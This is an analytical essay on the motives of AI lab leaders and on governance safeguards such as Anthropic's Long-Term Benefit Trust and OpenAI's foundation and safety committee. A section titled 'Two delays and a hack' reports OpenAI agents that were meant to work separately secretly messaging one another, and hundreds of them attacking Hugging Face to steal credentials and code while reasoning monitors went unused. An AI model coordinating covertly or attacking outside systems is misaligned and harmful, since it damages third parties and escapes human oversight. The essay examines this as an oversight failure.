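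A leader can also choose which of several true reasons to emphasize. When Anthropic announced its new scaling policy, it discussed ambiguous tests, slow governments and requirements it couldn't meet alone, but in its comment to Business Insider it put heightened competition first. These explanations are compatible but suggest different motives. A reader of the announcement alone would think the science of testing mattered a great deal, while the comment alone suggests that rivals forced the company to change its policy.

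Most of the stated reasons are ones a leader could give whatever their motives. A sincere believer would say "We must stay at the front to make AI safer", but so would someone who wanted power, fame or money and ran a lab with a reputation for safety. A statement helps distinguish motives only if leaders with some motives would be less likely to make it. Pachocki's admission that his figures would help competitors is slightly better evidence than average because it was true, went against OpenAI's commercial interests, and was easy to leave out.

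Leaders may not know their own motives. A lab leader who sincerely reports acting for safety could be deceiving themselves, as Bengio says he did for years.

### Why five cases are too few

Even an informative case changes the odds less than one might expect. The table below shows how the odds of the five accounts, equally likely at first, change after each of Anthropic's two decisions in February. The probability of each decision under each account is invented.

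| Account | Chance of refusing the Pentagon | Chance of dropping the pause | Probability at the start | After the refusal | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Control | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| Legacy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Outside pressure | 30% | 80% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Pay horizon | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 11% |

The observer assumed that a leader motivated by belief was three times as likely to refuse the Pentagon as one motivated by money, but after both decisions still thinks belief is probably not the right explanation. The second decision also cancelled much of the evidence from the first about outside pressure. In the calculation, only one explanation can be true, though a real leader could have all five motives at once.

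More cases would help if they were independent. If each one favoured the true account over a particular rival by 1.5 to 1, five independent cases would together favour it by about 7.6 to 1, and it would take eight to pass 20 to 1. But the five episodes here come from two companies. Anthropic made its February decisions in the same week, and its December reply was a direct response to OpenAI. If the five amount to about three independent cases, the odds are only 3.4 to 1.

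Timing should be the best test of the pay explanation, but it is hard to use at Anthropic. The company raised money in February, published its prospectus in late October, listed on November 19, and will let insiders sell a large batch of shares on December 15. More than 40% of the days in 2026 fall within a month of one of those dates. The two February decisions and Kaplan's reply fall on such days, but many decisions would by chance, and the refusal was the opposite of what the theory predicts. The lock-up will keep releasing shares through the winter, so almost everything Anthropic does then will happen close to a sale.

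Leaders' circumstances also differ in several ways at once. Altman has no direct equity, no special votes, a nonprofit overseeing his company and a staff that once threatened to leave with him. Amodei has equity, a giving pledge, a share in the founders' votes and a trust that elects most of his board. Any of these differences could explain why the two behave differently. A better comparison would change one thing at a time, such as when a leader receives shares and continues to run the same lab against the same rivals.

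Finally, companies announced four of these five episodes themselves, and the fifth became public because a lawsuit forced a witness to testify. Labs have an incentive to publicise their sacrifices but not their shortened tests, so a list of famous decisions will make leaders look more careful than they are. A fairer sample would cover every major release at several labs and include the planned and actual testing time, how close rivals were, and when insiders could next sell their shares.

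## Which safeguards fit which motive

A safeguard against one motive can make another harder to check. Founder voting control protects a careful leader from impatient investors, but it also makes a leader who loves power answerable to fewer people. Taking away a chief executive's shares removes a reason to rush before a sale, but the board can then no longer make those shares depend on safety. Boards and regulators therefore need some idea of what drives a leader before they choose a safeguard.

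### Remedies and how they fail

If pay drives the decision, longer vesting and deferred pay make leaders wait for their money until any harm has had time to appear. In the early-release example above, a lock would have to cover at least two thirds of the leader's shares to change the decision. It would not deter damage the company never pays for, and a leader may be able to borrow against locked shares. Long vesting also makes it expensive to resign in protest, as Coxon did.

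If outside holdings are the problem, the usual remedies are disclosure, recusal and sale. Disclosure makes the leader's stake in a supplier known to others and recusal takes the final decision away from the leader, but only a sale removes the stake. Private shares can be hard to sell, so Altman might get much less than the paper value of his Helion stake if he had to sell it. A sale would also do little for safety, because this conflict mainly affects how OpenAI spends its money.

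A leader who wants control should be subject to limits they can't undo, such as an outside veto over releases or directors they can't remove. These limits work because overseers can act without the leader's permission during a dispute. They fail if the leader chooses the overseers or controls what information they get. Overseers with the power to dismiss a leader might also use it against one who is being careful.

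For a leader who wants a place in history, the best safeguard is probably to make caution visible by publishing how long each lab tested a model and who was responsible for each accident. But leaders may then put their effort into whatever gets published.

A leader who believes in a mission needs outside checks on their reasoning. People who don't share that belief could examine the lab's evidence and test its claim that it does more good than harm by racing. The leader could also write down in advance what result would make them stop, which makes it harder to change the condition later. But evaluators may depend on the lab for access, or come to share its views. A sincere leader can also listen to them and carry on, because access to the lab's evidence doesn't give them a veto over its decisions.

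If competition determines what labs do, rules have to bind every lab. A lab that slows down alone loses customers, but a law can slow its rivals too. Such a law fails if regulators can't detect violations, if it doesn't cover a strong competitor, or if the labs shape it so that it requires only what they already do. Its great advantage is that, when enforced, it restrains greedy and sincere leaders equally, so it doesn't depend on judging their motives correctly.

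### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on the idea that people with no financial interest in a lab will judge its risks better than its owners do. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, stockholders in an ordinary company can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. The public bears much of the risk from AI but has none of these powers. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. That class now consists of one share, which has no economic rights but lets the trustees elect a majority of the board.

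The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg names the four people who held them at the time of the October prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

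Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. Anthropic has said that they do this "in consultation with" the company. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026).

None of the four became known through work on AI safety. Two of the original trustees had that expertise: Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation. Both left, and the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was already raising the concern that people without that expertise might replace them.

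The trust elects four of the seven directors, but in practice its appointees have often not been a majority. They became one in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic. That was two months after the company dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that another of the trust's directors resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's appointees had therefore held a majority for less than seven weeks.

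The empty seat left three directors from the trust and three others, two of whom were Dario and Daniela Amodei. Before the listing, the rules let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided a split vote about a risky model, and the trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

The trustees' other powers are modest. They advise the company and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't stop a release themselves and can influence that decision only by choosing or removing directors.

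### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Its lawyers, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried thought this override made Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's, because trustees who could lose their posts would push the company in their preferred direction but back down before investors revolted.

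According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's cofounders and staff have together been able to overrule the trust since the listing. The cofounders would use the Class F share, and the staff would use their own class of stock, Class E. The cofounders therefore can't undo the limit without the employees' support.

This makes the trust a weaker safeguard against leaders who want control. The power to overrule it belongs to the leaders it oversees and the staff who work for them. In a dispute over a delayed model, those staff would also have their own shares to protect, though the hundreds who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement might side with the trustees.

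Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough cofounders have left that the Class F share lapses. But he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

So far the trust is known mainly for appointing directors. No outlet appears to have reported the trustees blocking or delaying a release, or removing a director, over safety. Fried said in June 2026 that nobody had yet tested the arrangement. The trustees may have influenced decisions privately or never disagreed with the company about anything important.

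### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which set conditions for the company's restructuring, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. In safety and security decisions, the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general obtained matching commitments, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

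The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to halt a release, even one that its own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director.

The rules on directors' own money are looser. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides who meets this test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed parts of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI had recently appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers. This might make them less willing to quarrel with a supplier, though it gives them no obvious reason to favour risky releases.

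Almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had not named anyone by September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

The foundation itself has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and the foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. A safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would therefore cost the foundation almost $20 billion that it could have given away. The directors wouldn't lose this money personally, but they face the same temptation as a donor who has pledged shares. The agreement requires them to ignore the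 money when they decide on safety, but nobody can easily check whether they do.

The foundation's control isn't permanent either. Its board can give up the special shares that let it appoint directors. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to weaker rights for those shares. Fried suspects that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation, the company would ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

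### Two delays and a hack

OpenAI's committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. This is better evidence than any published policy, because the committee slowed the company down. But he didn't say how long the delays lasted, and a company might resist a long delay more than a short one.

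The committee's record looks less reassuring after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, which Not For Private Gain reconstructs from OpenAI's disclosures. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On June 27, its responders linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. It had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

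OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation, but it hasn't said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The case shows why a veto over releases isn't enough, since these models did damage before OpenAI released them. The committee's authority also covers development, but it can't stop a test it doesn't know about. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work.

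### What disinterest can't supply

An overseer has to learn about a problem, understand it and be willing to act. Suppose a committee hears about 40% of serious problems, judges half of those correctly, and acts on 60% of the ones it judges correctly, so it stops 12% of all serious problems. If removing its members' financial interests raises the share of correctly judged problems it acts on to 90%, it stops 18%. If it instead keeps its biased members but hires investigators, so that it hears about 80% of problems and judges three quarters of them correctly, it stops 36%.

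Having no financial interest can even reduce trustees' will to act, because they don't stand to lose billions, as an owner might, if they fail to find out what is going wrong. They have no financial reason to spend a weekend reading test results or to start a fight with the chief executive, and could end up like the bureaucratic chief executives who worried Jensen and Murphy. Concern for their reputations might motivate them, but trustees who stay quiet are seldom blamed for an accident.

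The overseers also depend on the companies they oversee. OpenAI must give its foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This right is formally strong, but nearly all the directors who would have to use it against the company also help run the company.

Even disinterested people who are willing to act can fail badly. Fried and Reiter take their main warning from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the company's Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee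 permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023, which he thinks left the company less safe. But he knows of only three companies that have let such guardians override investors, and the guardians at one of them, Anthropic, haven't yet faced a public fight. Two failures can't show that the idea never works. Both were public fights against a more powerful opponent, and a scholar would have a much harder time finding quiet successes like the delays Kolter described.

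### Giving away the votes with the money

The cofounders' giving pledge would become a real safeguard against some motives if they transferred 80% of their Anthropic shares now, irrevocably and with their votes, to an independent body. Dario Amodei has given up ownership of the shares in his donor-advised funds, but he still votes them.

The seven would hand over about 1.33 billion shares, worth $161 billion at the December 3 price. The ordinary votes on those shares wouldn't matter much while the cofounders kept the Class F share, so the table includes a stronger version in which they also transfer 80% of that share's votes. The table uses a rough estimate of 9.5 billion voting shares, which leaves out the non-voting stock held by companies such as Amazon and Google.

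| Share of the general vote | Now | Shares and their ordinary votes | Also 80% of the Class F votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounders | 59% | 52% | 12% |
| Independent body | 0% | 7% | 47% |
| Other shareholders | 41% | 41% | 41% |

The weaker version leaves the cofounders in charge. In the stronger version, the body could outvote them with fewer than a tenth of the other shareholders' votes. The cofounders and staff would probably also need the body's agreement to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would fix the trust's biggest weakness. Anthropic would have to rewrite the rules of the Founder LLC, which now give each member one vote.

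Either version would mainly affect the pay motive by removing doubt about whether the cofounders will keep their promise. They would still have a personal reason to avoid a delay, because each would keep a fifth of their shares. To lengthen their pay horizon, they would have to lock up those shares too.

The charitable motive would survive for as long as the body held Anthropic stock and supported causes the cofounders cared about. The body would also depend on the share price. With $161 billion in a single company, it would be nearly as exposed as OpenAI's foundation, and a 10% fall in the price would cost its charities $16 billion. The cofounders could avoid this by giving one body the votes but no financial stake, and giving the financial stake to another body that would sell the shares on a fixed schedule. The voting body would then need its own experts and access to the company, or it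 would have the same weaknesses as the existing trust.

A transfer would do little about the other motives. A cofounder who wanted to be first, or who believed that Anthropic had to stay at the front, would feel just as strongly afterward. Rivals would still release models, staff would still hold their shares, and the company would still have to pay for computing. A careful leader would also lose some protection, because the body could vote with investors against that leader.

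The cofounders' response to such a proposal would be some evidence of their motives. Leaders who care mostly about control could accept the weaker version, which costs them no more than they have already promised, but they would have a strong reason to refuse the stronger one.
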